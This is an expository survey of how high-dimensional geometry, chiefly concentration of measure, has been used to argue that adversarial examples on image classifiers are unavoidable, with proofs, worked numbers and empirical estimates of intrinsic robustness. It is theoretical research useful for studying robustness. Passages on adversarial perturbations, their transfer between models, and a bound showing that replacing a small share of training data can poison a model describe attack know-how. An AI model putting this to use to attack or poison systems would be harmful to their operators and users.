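# How impossibility arguments from high-dimensional geometry have fared in machine learning safety

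## Concentration of measure and the form of the impossibility arguments

Researchers have used the geometry of spaces with very many dimensions to argue that some failures in machine learning safety are unavoidable. The best known of these arguments concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as photographs, that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes) get them wrong. Other arguments are that engineers cannot cleanly remove a concept from a trained model or change one of its stored facts without affecting others, or that a search through the possible AI systems has almost no chance of finding a safe one. The arguments rely on a few geometric facts. The main one is concentration of measure, which Vitali Milman put forward in the early 1970s, building on Paul Lévy's earlier work on the sphere.

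Geometry applies to machine learning because nearly everything in machine learning is represented as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per number. A 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, has three brightness values per pixel, so it is a point in a space with 3,072 axes. A neural network turns its input into a new list of numbers at each layer, and *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (Levin, 2026) describes layer widths of 4,096 or more as common. The network itself is also a point, in a space with one axis for each adjustable parameter. Much of the dispute over the impossibility arguments is about whether a theorem about "most points" of such a space also holds for most images, most internal states or most models.

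### Oranges and cubes in many dimensions

*Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) begins with the example of peeling an orange. Most of the orange remains after peeling, but almost nothing would remain of a ball in 1,000 dimensions, because nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies just under its surface. Shrinking the radius of a d-dimensional ball by 1% multiplies its volume by 0.99 to the power d, which leaves 97% of the volume in three dimensions and about 0.004% in 1,000.

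A cube with sides of length 1 has volume 1 in any number of dimensions d, but its long diagonal has length √d. In 3,072 dimensions, the middle of each face is half a unit from the cube's centre, each corner is almost 28 units away, and a random point in the cube is typically 16 units away. Bandeira and colleagues summarise this by saying that most of the cube's volume is in its corners.

For the safety arguments, the concentration of volume near a ball's equator matters more than its concentration near the surface. In two dimensions, a slab centred on the equator of a ball of radius 1 must be almost 2 units thick to hold 99% of the volume, which is nearly the full width of the disc. In 1,000 dimensions, a thickness of about 0.16 is enough. The same thickness works for any equator, because any direction can serve as "north".

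### The half-sphere bound

Take the surface of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, and weight its points evenly by area. Choose any set that covers half of it. The set might be the northern hemisphere, or a thousand scattered patches. Now add every point that lies within a distance e of the set, going along the surface; the result is the expansion of the set. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, use the following bound, where exp(x) means 2.718… to the power x. The expansion covers at least

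1 − 0.627 · exp(−(n − 1)e²/2)

of the sphere. On a unit sphere the walk from pole to equator has length 1.57, so a step of e = 0.1 is about 6% of that walk. The table gives the guaranteed coverage for that step, along with a sharper bound and the exact value for a hemisphere.

| Dimensions (n) | Bound above | Sharper bound | Exact, for a hemisphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38% | 51% | 55% |
| 100 | 62% | 70% | 84% |
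| 3,072 | all but 1.3 in 10 million | all but 1.1 in 10 million | all but 1.5 in 100 million |

The 38% is a correct lower bound but a useless one, since the set covered half the sphere before it was expanded. The constant 0.627 is √(π/8), from a version of the inequality in a 1986 book by Milman and Gideon Schechtman, and it is too large to give useful bounds for small steps in low dimensions. *Optimal constants in concentration inequalities on the sphere* (Aubrun, Jenkinson and Szarek, 2024) proves the tidier bound in the third column, 1 − ½ · exp(−ne²/2), for every n above 2. By 3,072 dimensions, the choice of constant hardly matters.

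Lévy's isoperimetric inequality is why the argument works for a starting set of any shape. Among all subsets of the sphere with a given area, round caps have the smallest boundary and gain the least area when expanded by a fixed distance. Scattered patches have more boundary, so the same expansion adds more area. A hemisphere is the round cap that covers exactly half the sphere, so its area after expansion is a lower bound for every other set of that size.

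That calculation also shows where the effect comes from. At a distance θ from the equator, the circle of latitude has radius cos θ times the equator's, so on an ordinary globe the circle at θ = 0.1 is 99.5% as long as the equator. In n dimensions the "circle" of latitude is an (n − 2)-dimensional surface, and its size shrinks as cos θ to the power n − 2. For n = 3,072, the surface at θ = 0.1 is 0.995 to the power 3,070, or about two ten-millionths, of the equator's size, so almost none of the sphere's area lies beyond that latitude.

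The concentration function measures this behaviour. For each distance e, it gives the largest share of the space that can lie farther than e from a set covering at least half of it. On the sphere with e = 0.1, it falls from 0.45 in three dimensions to 0.16 in a hundred and about 0.000000015 in 3,072. A family of spaces is called a Lévy family if this function falls towards zero as the dimension grows. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, list many such families, including the cube and the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, and remark that natural spaces seem more likely to be Lévy families than not.

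### Four facts that are easy to run together

Concentration of measure is a property of a space, a distance and a way of weighting points, so it is not specific to spheres. Talagrand (1994), in *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces*, explored it for sequences of independent random events. Roughly, as on the sphere, most points are close to any set that has at least half the probability. An example is the set of all possible records of 10,000 fair coin tosses, where the distance between two records is the number of tosses on which they differ. Slightly more than half of all records have at least 5,000 heads. About 99.9% have at least 4,850, so changing at most 150 tosses (1.5% of them) turns any of these into a record with at least 5,000 heads.

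Localization is a property of a probability distribution within a space. A class of images, for example, is localized if most of its probability falls in a region of exponentially small volume. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, define this precisely: at least 1 − δ of the probability lies in a set whose volume is at most C · exp(−nε), for a constant C and a rate ε. They call such a distribution "concentrated". Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, switched to "localized" to prevent confusion with concentration of measure, because the two properties have opposing effects.

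Pal and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which all of class 1 lies within a distance 0.1 of a single point P on the sphere, and class 2 is spread evenly over the rest. On an ordinary globe, the patch around P takes up 0.25% of the surface. In 3,072 dimensions, its share is less than one part in 10 to the power 3,000. Concentration of measure helps the classifier here, because nearly all of class 2 lies close to the equator that has P as its pole, about 1.5 units from the patch. If the boundary is drawn halfway between the patch and the equator, nearly every point in either class would stay on its own side under any small perturbation.

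Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly orthogonal. The cosine of the angle between a random unit vector in d dimensions and a fixed one is the random vector's coordinate along the fixed one. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same average, so each averages 1/d and a typical cosine has size 1/√d. That is 0.58 in three dimensions but only 1/64, or about 0.016, in 4,096 dimensions, where the angle is typically within about one degree of a right angle. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) derived the whole distribution in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*. As the dimension grows, the angles form a bell curve around 90 degrees whose width shrinks as 1/√d.

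At most d directions in d-dimensional space can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but many more can be nearly so. *Approximation with Random Bases* (2015) estimates how many random directions are likely to be nearly perpendicular in pairs, and the number grows exponentially with the dimension. In 4,096 dimensions, its formula gives even odds that about 23,000 random directions keep every pairwise cosine below 0.1. With a limit of 0.2, the number is about 5 × 10¹⁷. Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, would need such nearly perpendicular directions. Near-orthogonality follows from the same concentration near the equator as the half-sphere bound, but it describes random directions, and a direction picked out by training need not behave like a random one.

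A set has measure zero if it has no volume, so a random draw from the space lands in it with probability zero. This can happen even in low dimensions. For example, the equator of a globe has measure zero because a line has no area. Grey pictures also have measure zero within the space of colour pictures (treating brightness as continuous), because their red, green and blue values must agree exactly at every pixel. Yet people take grey pictures all the time with black-and-white cameras, so probability zero under random draws does not mean that something is rare in the world.

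A set of measure zero can also lie close to almost every point. On the unit sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the equator still has measure zero, yet all but about 3 in 100 million of the sphere's points lie within 0.1 of it. Showing that a random point has zero probability of landing in a set therefore doesn't establish whether the set is close to most points, and the reverse inference fails too.

### What counts as a small change

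Whether a perturbation is "small" depends on how its size is measured. The l2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any single coordinate. Mean squared distortion is the average squared change per coordinate, which equals the squared l2 distance divided by the number of dimensions.

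If brightness values run from 0 to 1, shifting all 3,072 values of a small photograph by 0.01 gives an l-infinity distance of 0.01, an l2 distance of 0.55, and a mean squared distortion of 0.0001. Changing a single value by 0.55 instead gives the same l2 distance and mean squared distortion, but an l-infinity distance 55 times larger. In a photograph of 400 by 400 pixels, the uniform shift of 0.01 has an l2 length of 6.9, although it looks no stronger. Mean squared distortion is therefore fairer than l2 for comparing changes across image sizes.

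Once a distance between inputs is chosen, an adversarial example can be defined exactly. Shafahi and colleagues say that a point x from class c has an adversarial example at distance e if some point within e of x receives a label other than c. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues distinguish three definitions in the literature. The first requires the altered input to receive a label different from the original input's true label, the second a label different from the one the classifier gave the original input, and the third a label that is wrong for the altered input itself. Under the third definition, an adversarial example must lie in the classifier's error region, the set of inputs it labels wrongly, so a perfect classifier has none. The three definitions nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and the changes are too small to alter what a picture shows.

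### The common form of the argument

Stripped of their subject matter, the impossibility arguments look roughly like this:

1. The space concentrates under a reference measure, meaning the way of weighting points (evenly, by a Gaussian, by parameter volume) that decides which sets count as large.
2. The bad set is not negligible under that measure, or else the good set is tiny.
3. The real data, or the real systems, are spread the way the reference measure is.
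4. The distance or volume in the theorem is the one that matters in practice.

Therefore nearly every real input is a small change away from failure, or nearly every real system is bad. Not every argument relies equally on all four. For example, a claim that safe systems have zero volume relies on the second half of premise 2 and hardly uses premise 1.

Where premise 1 is needed, it is usually a theorem, and nobody disputes it for spheres, cubes or Gaussians. Premise 2 requires only a small error rate, and 1% is enough on the sphere in 3,072 dimensions. The half-sphere bound starts from a set covering half the space, and a decent classifier errs on far less than that, so Mahloujifar and colleagues use concentration twice. Suppose the error region covers 1% of the sphere, and consider the points more than 0.051 away from it. If they made up at least half the sphere, then expanding them by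 0.051 would cover more than 99% of it, by the sharper bound in the table. But that expansion cannot touch the error region, which covers 1%. So these points make up less than half the sphere, and the error region expanded by 0.051 covers at least half. Expanding it by another 0.1 then covers all but about one point in ten million.

Premise 4 can fail unnoticed because "distance" can refer to different metrics. Take the cube of images with 3,072 values between 0 and 1, and let the starting set be the half of the cube where the first value is below 0.5. Under l2, an expansion of 1.6 covers the whole cube, and a bound from Shafahi and colleagues guarantees at least 99.99% coverage for any other starting set that fills half the cube. A distance of 1.6 seems small in a cube with a diagonal of 55, and spread evenly over the image it changes each value by about 0.03. But if no value may change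 by more than 0.03, which is an l-infinity limit, expanding the same set covers only 53% of the cube, even in a million dimensions. The l2 expansion covers the whole cube only because it allows the entire change to fall on one value.

Premise 3 is usually the empirical one. A theorem about a sphere cannot settle where photographs lie in the space of possible pixel values, and there is reason to doubt that they are spread evenly. Levin gives the example of face photographs at 256 by 256 pixels, which lie in a space of 196,608 dimensions but may vary in only a few hundred ways, such as pose, lighting, expression and identity. Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether the space of real images concentrates.

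The argument can survive some departure from an even spread. One measure of that departure is a class's density ceiling, the highest value of its probability density relative to the uniform density. An even spread over the whole sphere has a ceiling of 1. If the ceiling is V, the chance that a point of the class falls in a leftover region is at most V times that region's share of the sphere. For 3,072 dimensions and a step of 0.1, the first bound limits that share to about 1.3 parts in 10 million. A ceiling of 1,000 therefore limits the chance to about 1.3 in 10,000, but with a ceiling above 7.4 million the bound guarantees nothing.

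A ceiling of seven million is easy to reach in 3,072 dimensions. Even a restriction as slight as keeping every value of an image within 99% of the available range confines the images to 4 parts in 10¹⁴ of the cube, which implies a ceiling above 20 trillion. Yet a sphere-bound guarantee can still hold with a ceiling that high if the step grows from 0.1 to 0.15, so a large ceiling is not enough to defeat the guarantee. The leftover region and the volume of the class both shrink exponentially as dimensions are added, and the result depends on which shrinks faster. In the example with class 1 packed around P, the volume of the class shrinks faster, by a margin of thousands of powers of ten. For real photographs, which shrinks faster has to be measured.

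If the measurement contradicts premise 3, the proof of inevitability fails, but it does not follow that a robust classifier exists. Localized classes can still be impossible to tell apart. Pal and colleagues give the simplest case, in which two classes are concentrated in the same tiny region and no classifier can be accurate, let alone robust.

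## The theorems that adversarial examples are inevitable

In 2018, four groups published proofs that adversarial examples must exist under certain conditions. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied points spread evenly over two spheres. Mahloujifar and colleagues covered every space with concentration of measure. Shafahi and colleagues covered classes on a sphere or in a cube, provided each class's density stays below an upper limit. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that a smooth function turns random noise into images. All four proofs rely on concentration of measure, but they differ in what makes the bad set large enough (premise 2) and in how the data must be distributed (premise 3).

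### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer and colleagues wanted a task whose geometry they knew exactly. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions that lies on one of two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which. It can get every point right simply by checking whether the distance from the centre is more than, say, 1.15.

A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million random points, made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. A search program then looked for mistakes by starting from a random point and moving it step by step in the direction that most increased the network's error, while keeping it on its own sphere so that the correct answer never changed. On the inner sphere, the nearest error it found was on average only 0.18 from a random point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

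Their theorem relates this distance to the error rate. Suppose a classifier mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere, and let z be the number of standard deviations above the mean at which the top share μ of a bell curve begins. The average distance from a random point to the nearest error is then at most about z/√n. This is because, among all error sets that cover the same share of the sphere, a round cap has the greatest average distance from a random point. A single coordinate of a random point follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√n, so a cap that covers a share μ begins only z/√n above the equator, and nearly all points lie close to the equator.

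In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% limits the average distance to the nearest error to at most 0.10. Cutting the error rate to one in a million, a factor of 10,000, only raises that limit to 0.21. Gilmer and colleagues compared this limit with 60 trained networks of three different designs, and in all of them the nearest errors were about as far away as the theorem allows. The errors were therefore not placed unusually badly, since on a sphere with this many dimensions even a small error rate puts the average point close to an error.

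The theorem applies only to networks that make some errors. One of the three designs, a network that squares its internal values, suits this task. Trained on an unlimited supply of fresh points, it reached a perfect solution without adversarial examples. With only a million training points, its estimated error rate was below one in a billion, but its decision boundary was wrong along most of the 500 axes and adversarial examples existed. When a network started from a perfect solution, further training lowered the average loss, but within 1,000 steps the search could find adversarial examples.

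Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe the spheres result as showing that adversarial examples exist even for an optimal classifier. This is a misreading, since the perfect network is a counterexample. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also gives a method for building a robust classifier for the two spheres from training data. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that, on this dataset, defending against small perturbations requires greatly reducing the error rate. They doubted that this holds for real images, because on handwritten digits they could construct an error set similar in size to a trained network's but about five times farther from the data.

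### From spheres to any space that concentrates

Mahloujifar and colleagues extended the argument from the sphere to any space, using the concentration function α(b), where b is a distance. If a classifier's error rate is greater than α(b₁), then more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error, and all but at most a share α(b₂) lie within b₁ + b₂ of one. The proof uses the two-stage expansion already described for an error region covering 1% of the sphere, and it assumes nothing about the classifier except its error rate.

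The theorem therefore applies to every Lévy family. Besides spheres, cubes and Gaussians, these include the possible orderings of a list and the rotations of n-dimensional space. In the most common kind of Lévy family, if typical distances are scaled to about 1, a classifier with a fixed error rate, such as 1%, has an error within a distance proportional to 1/√n of almost every input. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses concentration on the group of rotations to prove that adversarial examples exist for image-processing networks with random weights, so the randomness is in the network rather than the data.

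In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) calculated bounds for strings of n random bits. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of strings, flipping about 1.17√n bits is enough to turn half of all strings into ones it gets wrong, and 2.34√n is enough for 99%. For strings of 10,000 bits, that is 117 and 234 flips. They acknowledge that such bounds do not cover the distributions that produce images or voices.

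Premise 3 is far less of a problem for another result by Mahloujifar and colleagues, on poisoning, which means tampering with the training data instead of the input. A training set of m independently drawn examples is a point in a space with m coordinates. Talagrand's inequality applies to that space however each example is distributed, so it doesn't matter if the images occupy a tiny region. Suppose a training procedure has a probability δ of producing a bad model by chance. An attacker can raise that probability to 1 − γ by replacing at most √(m · ln(1/(δγ))) examples, and the replacements can all be correctly labeled. With a million examples and an initial chance of 1%, about 3,000 replacements (0.3% of the data) raise the chance of a bad model to 99%.

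The theorem holds for learning procedures that always produce the same model from the same data, and "bad" can mean any property the attacker wants, such as failing on one chosen input. But the attacker has to see the whole training set before choosing what to replace, and the proof shows that suitable replacements exist without giving a way to find them.

### Which definition each theorem uses

Gilmer's theorem and Mahloujifar's main theorem both concern the distance to the error region, so neither applies to a perfect classifier. Diochnos and colleagues named the three definitions introduced earlier for the comparison each makes. Prediction change compares the classifier's answer on the altered input with its answer on the original input, corrupted instance compares it with the original input's true label, and error region compares it with the altered input's own true label.

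The choice of definition can change whether a classifier counts as robust. Suppose the inputs are strings of random bits, and the correct answer is "yes" when the first two bits are both 1. A classifier answers "yes" only when the first 40 bits are all 1. To change its answer on a typical string, an attacker has to flip every 0 among those 40 bits, which takes 20 flips on average, so the classifier looks very robust by the prediction-change definition. But because it almost always answers "no", an attacker can make it wrong by changing the correct answer to "yes", which takes one flip on average.

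The definitions disagree in the opposite way when a classifier is perfect. Suppose the two classes are the northern and southern halves of a high-dimensional sphere, and a classifier labels every point correctly. Nearly every northern point is so close to the equator that a small change moves it into the southern half, where the classifier labels it "south". The altered point is an adversarial example under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, but not under the error-region definition, because "south" is its correct label.

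| Theorem | How the data are spread | Definition | Covers a perfect classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Evenly over two spheres | Error region | No |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | By any measure that concentrates | Error region; prediction change in an appendix | Only in the appendix |
| Shafahi and colleagues | On a sphere or in a cube, with a density ceiling | Corrupted instance | Yes |
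| Fawzi and colleagues | As a smooth function of Gaussian noise | Prediction change | Yes |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues list Shafahi's theorem under the prediction-change definition. Strictly, Shafahi and colleagues compare the new label with the class the point came from, but they count points the classifier already gets wrong separately. For the remaining points, the two definitions are the same.

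### Proof of the sphere theorem

The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues for the sphere follows from the half-sphere bound in a few lines. Suppose a classifier labels every point of the sphere, and choose a class c whose label covers at most half of it. At most one label can cover more than half, so with ten classes at least nine qualify. Let V be the density ceiling of class c, and let e be the step size allowed to the attacker.

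1. The points that the classifier labels as something other than c cover at least half of the sphere.
2. By the half-sphere bound, expanding that set by e covers at least 1 − 0.627 · exp(−(n − 1)e²/2) of the sphere.
3. Call a point safe if the classifier labels it c and also gives the label c to everything within e of it. A safe point cannot lie in the expanded set, so the safe points cover at most 0.627 · exp(−(n − 1)e²/2) of the sphere.
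4. The density of class c is nowhere more than V times the uniform density. A random member of the class is therefore safe with a probability of at most V · 0.627 · exp(−(n − 1)e²/2).
5. Any member that is not safe is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within e. The probability of this is at least 1 − V · 0.627 · exp(−(n − 1)e²/2).

The proof doesn't use the classifier's error rate, so the theorem can cover perfect classifiers. The bad set is every point with a different label, which is automatically at least half of the sphere, so premise 2 is a very weak assumption.

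Adversarial examples are surprising because a tiny change to a photograph of a cat leaves it a photograph of a cat. If that is true of every member of the class, a classifier that always gives the correct label has no adversarial examples in that class. The theorem covers even this perfect classifier, so the class's density ceiling must be so high that the bound guarantees nothing. In 3,072 dimensions, with a step of 0.1, the ceiling must be at least 7.4 million. Such a class therefore cannot be spread anywhere near evenly over the space.

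### How little it takes to defeat the bound

In 3,072 dimensions, a class reaches the density ceiling of 7.4 million by evenly filling a region only about half a percent narrower than the whole space along each dimension. Such a region has about 1 in 7.5 million of the space's volume (0.99486 to the power 3,072).

On the sphere itself, the region can look almost like a hemisphere. On a globe, a class that evenly fills everything north of latitude 5.3 degrees would seem to be missing only a thin band beside the equator. But in 3,072 dimensions that band holds nearly all of the hemisphere's area, and the class's ceiling is about 7 million. If one class instead fills everything more than 0.1 north of the equator (5.7 degrees) and another fills everything more than 0.1 south of it, each has a ceiling of about 70 million. A classifier that divides the sphere at the equator labels both of these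 classes perfectly, and no point in either has an adversarial example within 0.1. In this case, a ceiling ten times the maximum the bound allows is enough for complete robustness.

Adding dimensions helps the guarantee only if the class is almost as wide as the space along each dimension. Each added dimension multiplies the share of safe points by about exp(−e²/2), but it also shrinks the class's share of the space. With e = 0.1, the two shares shrink at the same rate when the class is 0.5% narrower than the space along each dimension. If the difference in width is smaller, adding dimensions strengthens the guarantee. If it is larger, the guarantee is empty however many dimensions there are. With e = 0.03, the threshold drops to 0.045%.

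### The cube, with a corrected exponent

Images lie in a cube rather than on a sphere, and no simple rule is known for which shapes in a cube expand the least. Shafahi and colleagues therefore used the result for Gaussian space, where the set that expands least is always a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary).

They turn a Gaussian point into a point of the cube by replacing each coordinate with its percentile on the bell curve. This spreads the points evenly over the cube. It also shortens every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), or about 2.5, because the percentile curve is never steeper than 1/√(2π). A step of e in the cube therefore reaches at least as much as a step of 2.5e in Gaussian space. If U is the density ceiling of the class in the cube, the probability that a random member is misclassified or has an adversarial example within an l2 distance of e is at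 least

1 − U · exp(−πe²)/(2πe).

Shafahi and colleagues printed the theorem with 2π in place of π in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues noticed that the proof in their appendix gives only π, and they use the corrected form. With e = 1.6, as in the earlier cube example, the printed formula allows a density ceiling of up to 97 million, while the corrected one allows about 31,000.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also rewrite the bound in terms of mean squared distortion, γ, by replacing e² with nγ. The exponent becomes −πnγ, which makes it easy to see how wide a class must be for the bound to be useful. A γ of 0.0001 is equivalent to shifting every brightness value by 0.01. At that distortion, in very high dimensions, the theorem guarantees nothing for a class more than about 0.03% narrower than the cube along each axis.

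Shafahi and colleagues also prove a bound for attacks that may change only a few values, but by any amount. The probability that a random member of the class is misclassified, or can be made so by changing at most k values, is at least 1 − 2U · exp(−k²/n). For an evenly spread class in 3,072 dimensions, the bound reaches 99.9% when k is 150, or about 5% of the values. The density ceiling U enters this formula in the same way, so a narrow class makes this bound uninformative too.

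The cube theorem is weakest for l-infinity, the distance that studies of adversarial examples use most often. Its formula is the same for l-infinity as for l2, but an l-infinity change of 1 can turn black into white, so only changes far below 1 are interesting. For a change of 0.03, the simple formula gives a negative lower bound on the probability, even for an evenly spread class. A tighter version is more informative when the class is small. If a class fills a thousandth of the cube evenly and the classifier gives its label to a thousandth of the cube, at least 23% of the class is misclassified or vulnerable to an l-infinity change of 0.03. For a class and label that each fill half the cube, the figure is 6%. Shafahi and colleagues point to sets that expand almost as slowly as the formula allows, so the weakness is not an artefact of the proof.

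The l-infinity guarantee on the sphere is weaker than it looks. It looks much stronger there because the l-infinity distance between two points is never more than the distance along the surface. But a typical coordinate of a point on the unit sphere in 3,072 dimensions is only 0.018, so a change of 0.1 is more than five times the size of the coordinate itself.

### Images from a smooth generator

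The images in a class may vary in only a few hundred ways, in which case they form a thin sheet with no volume inside the cube. There is then no finite upper limit on their density, and the cube theorem guarantees nothing. Fawzi and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a generator, such as a neural network that produces pictures, turns a list of d random numbers from a Gaussian distribution into an image. The concentration occurs among these lists, so it doesn't matter how little of the cube the images fill.

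The generator has to be smooth. In the simplest case, this means that there is a number L such that moving the random input by some distance never moves the image by more than L times that distance. Take any classifier of images and label each random input with the class that its image receives. This divides the Gaussian space into regions. If no class has more than half of the probability, then for each class the inputs with some other label make up at least half of the space, and expanding them by a short distance covers nearly all of it. So nearly every random input is close to one with a different label, and smoothness carries this closeness over to the images. The share of images whose label changes under some perturbation of length s or less is at least

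1 − 1.25 · exp(−(s/L)²/2).

For s = 2L this is 83%. Whether 2L is a small change depends on d. If the images are scaled to the same average length as the random inputs, a typical image has length about √d. If L is 1, 2L is 20% of that length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000.

The altered image is itself a possible output of the generator, so this theorem does not rely on images that would never occur in the data. Allowing arbitrary pixel changes can only make the attacker's task easier, but Fawzi and colleagues show that any classifier can be modified to limit this advantage. The modified classifier gives the same answers on generated images, and fooling it with arbitrary changes takes at least half the distance needed when the altered image must be a generated one.

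They also prove that adversarial perturbations transfer between classifiers. Suppose two classifiers disagree on at most 5% of images, and neither gives any one label to more than 45% of them. Then for at least 73% of images, a single perturbation of length 2L or less changes both labels. This offers an explanation for why a perturbation designed for one model also fools another, which attackers had already exploited.

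To compare the bound with real classifiers, Fawzi and colleagues trained a generator with d = 100 on each of two sets of small colour pictures. For photographs of house numbers, the bound implies that a change of at most 36% of a typical image's length can fool a classifier on a quarter of images. Much smaller changes fooled the trained classifiers. About 3% was enough when the altered image had to be one the generator could produce, and 0.4% to 1.4% was enough without that restriction. On CIFAR-10 the bound was 10%, but an unrestricted change of 0.2% fooled even a network that had been trained on adversarial examples. Under the theorem's assumptions, the bound leaves room for a classifier perhaps 50 times more robust, so the theorem can't explain why existing classifiers are as fragile as they are.

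Premise 3 is now the claim that a smooth generator produces the data. If it does so only approximately, Fawzi and colleagues add the size of the mismatch between generated and real pictures to their bound on the average distance. The bound is then informative about tiny perturbations only if the mismatch is similarly tiny. Smoothness itself is also open to doubt. A smooth generator can change its output from a cat to a dog only by passing through pictures in between, and the theorem implies that in high dimensions most pictures are close to such a transition. A generator that takes the class as an input can jump from one class to another, which Fawzi and colleagues note makes it non-smooth.

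Fawzi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to people, since their theorem holds for every classifier, including human vision. If people are hard to fool with small changes, then natural images cannot come from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional. For a generator with dimension d = 100 there is no contradiction, because the bound guarantees only that large changes can fool a classifier. They also caution that the theorem limits the length of a perturbation, not how visible it is.

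### Ways around the theorems

Shafahi and colleagues discuss several ways a real system might escape their theorems. The most important is a very high density ceiling. They reply that the theorems remain relevant to images on a thin sheet, because one can thicken the sheet by adding a little random noise to every pixel and then look for adversarial examples near the thickened set. The density ceiling is then finite but can still be enormous. Noise of up to 0.01 in either direction turns a single image of 3,072 values into a cube with sides of 0.02, which fills one part in 10 to the power 5,219 of the space. To bring the ceiling down to the 31,000 that the bound allows at e = 1.6, a class would need more than 10 to the power 5,200 images that differ by more than the noise.

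The proofs assume that every point gets a label, but a classifier can also decline to answer. If most of the cube is marked "don't know", the labelled regions can be small and far apart. Shafahi and colleagues object that an attacker could still do damage by pushing ordinary images into the "don't know" region. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) proves that classifiers able to abstain can be robust, but making them stricter also makes them abstain more often on natural inputs, until they are useless. For problems with two classes, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti proved in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) that robustness improves only if ordinary performance gets worse, however the classifier chooses when to abstain. This trade-off may be acceptable for a system that can pass hard cases to a person.

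Another possibility is that adversarial examples exist but take too long to find. None of the four theorems provides an efficient search. But for inputs made of many independent parts, such as random bits, *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) gives attacks that run in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, n. It left the Gaussian case open. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) extended the attacks on such inputs to classifiers with much lower error rates, as long as the rate does not fall faster than every fixed power of 1/n. Attackers have seldom needed such guarantees to fool real image classifiers. Shafahi and colleagues report that other researchers had just broken a set of defences presented at a single 2018 conference.

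They also mention compressing images to fewer dimensions before classifying them. This could help if it loses little accuracy and does not raise the density ceiling much. They consider the accuracy condition harder to meet.

They called the question in their title "ill-posed". Every classification problem has some limit on robustness that no classifier can beat, but the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how one measures a perturbation. They considered it impossible to know the exact limit for real images, but suspected that for complex images it might be far worse than intuition suggests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says that the sphere theorem by itself probably does not explain the adversarial examples that people meet in practice.

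## Whether real images meet the theorems' assumptions

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues developed a way to estimate from a set of images how much concentration of measure limits robustness. Two of them had co-written the 2018 theorem that covers every concentrating space, so they were checking whether their own result applied to real data.

### Searching for an error region that expands slowly

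The share of inputs vulnerable to a change of size e is the share that lies within distance e of the error region. This share can differ widely between two classifiers with the same error rate, because expanding one error region by e may take in far more inputs than expanding the other.

Among all regions that hold at least a given share of the images, such as 5%, Mahloujifar and colleagues looked for the one whose expansion holds the fewest. If even that region's expansion holds 90% of the images, no classifier that errs on 5% or more can be robust on more than 10%. This maximum is called intrinsic robustness, and it equals 1 minus the share of images in the smallest expansion.

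The true distribution of photographs is unknown and nobody can try every region, so the method counts sample pictures instead of computing probabilities, and it allows only regions with simple shapes. Without that restriction, a search could draw a region tightly around 5% of the samples, and the expanded region might contain none of the other samples but many new pictures. When the group tried regions defined by a neural network, the results on training pictures did not carry over to test pictures. For l-infinity changes, they used everything outside a set of boxes, and for l2 changes, they used everything inside a set of balls. They proved that the estimate approaches the true value as the number of shapes and the number of samples grow together at suitable rates.

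For l-infinity, the search program first finds the pictures that have many close neighbours, groups them into clusters and draws a box around each cluster. The error region is everything outside the boxes, so it consists of unusual pictures in sparse parts of the space. Expanding this region covers the edges of the boxes but reaches few of the pictures inside them.

On CIFAR-10, with every brightness value allowed to change by up to 8/255, the program found a region that held 5.9% of test pictures and grew to 18.1% when those changes were allowed for. To compare more fairly with a real classifier, the group matched the error rate of a network that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples. That network erred on 12.7% of ordinary pictures, and attacks on it succeeded on 53%, while a region holding 14.2% of pictures grew to only 29%. The gap was much smaller on MNIST,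 a collection of handwritten digits, where attacks on the trained network succeeded on 10.7% of digits and the best region grew to 8.3%. Concentration could therefore account for most of the network's weakness on digits but not on photographs.

### Half-spaces instead of boxes

Any region that a search finds gives only an upper limit on the smallest possible expansion, because another region may expand less. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) searched over half-spaces and found regions that expand much less than the boxes. Expanding a half-space gives another half-space, so a program can compute the expansion exactly.

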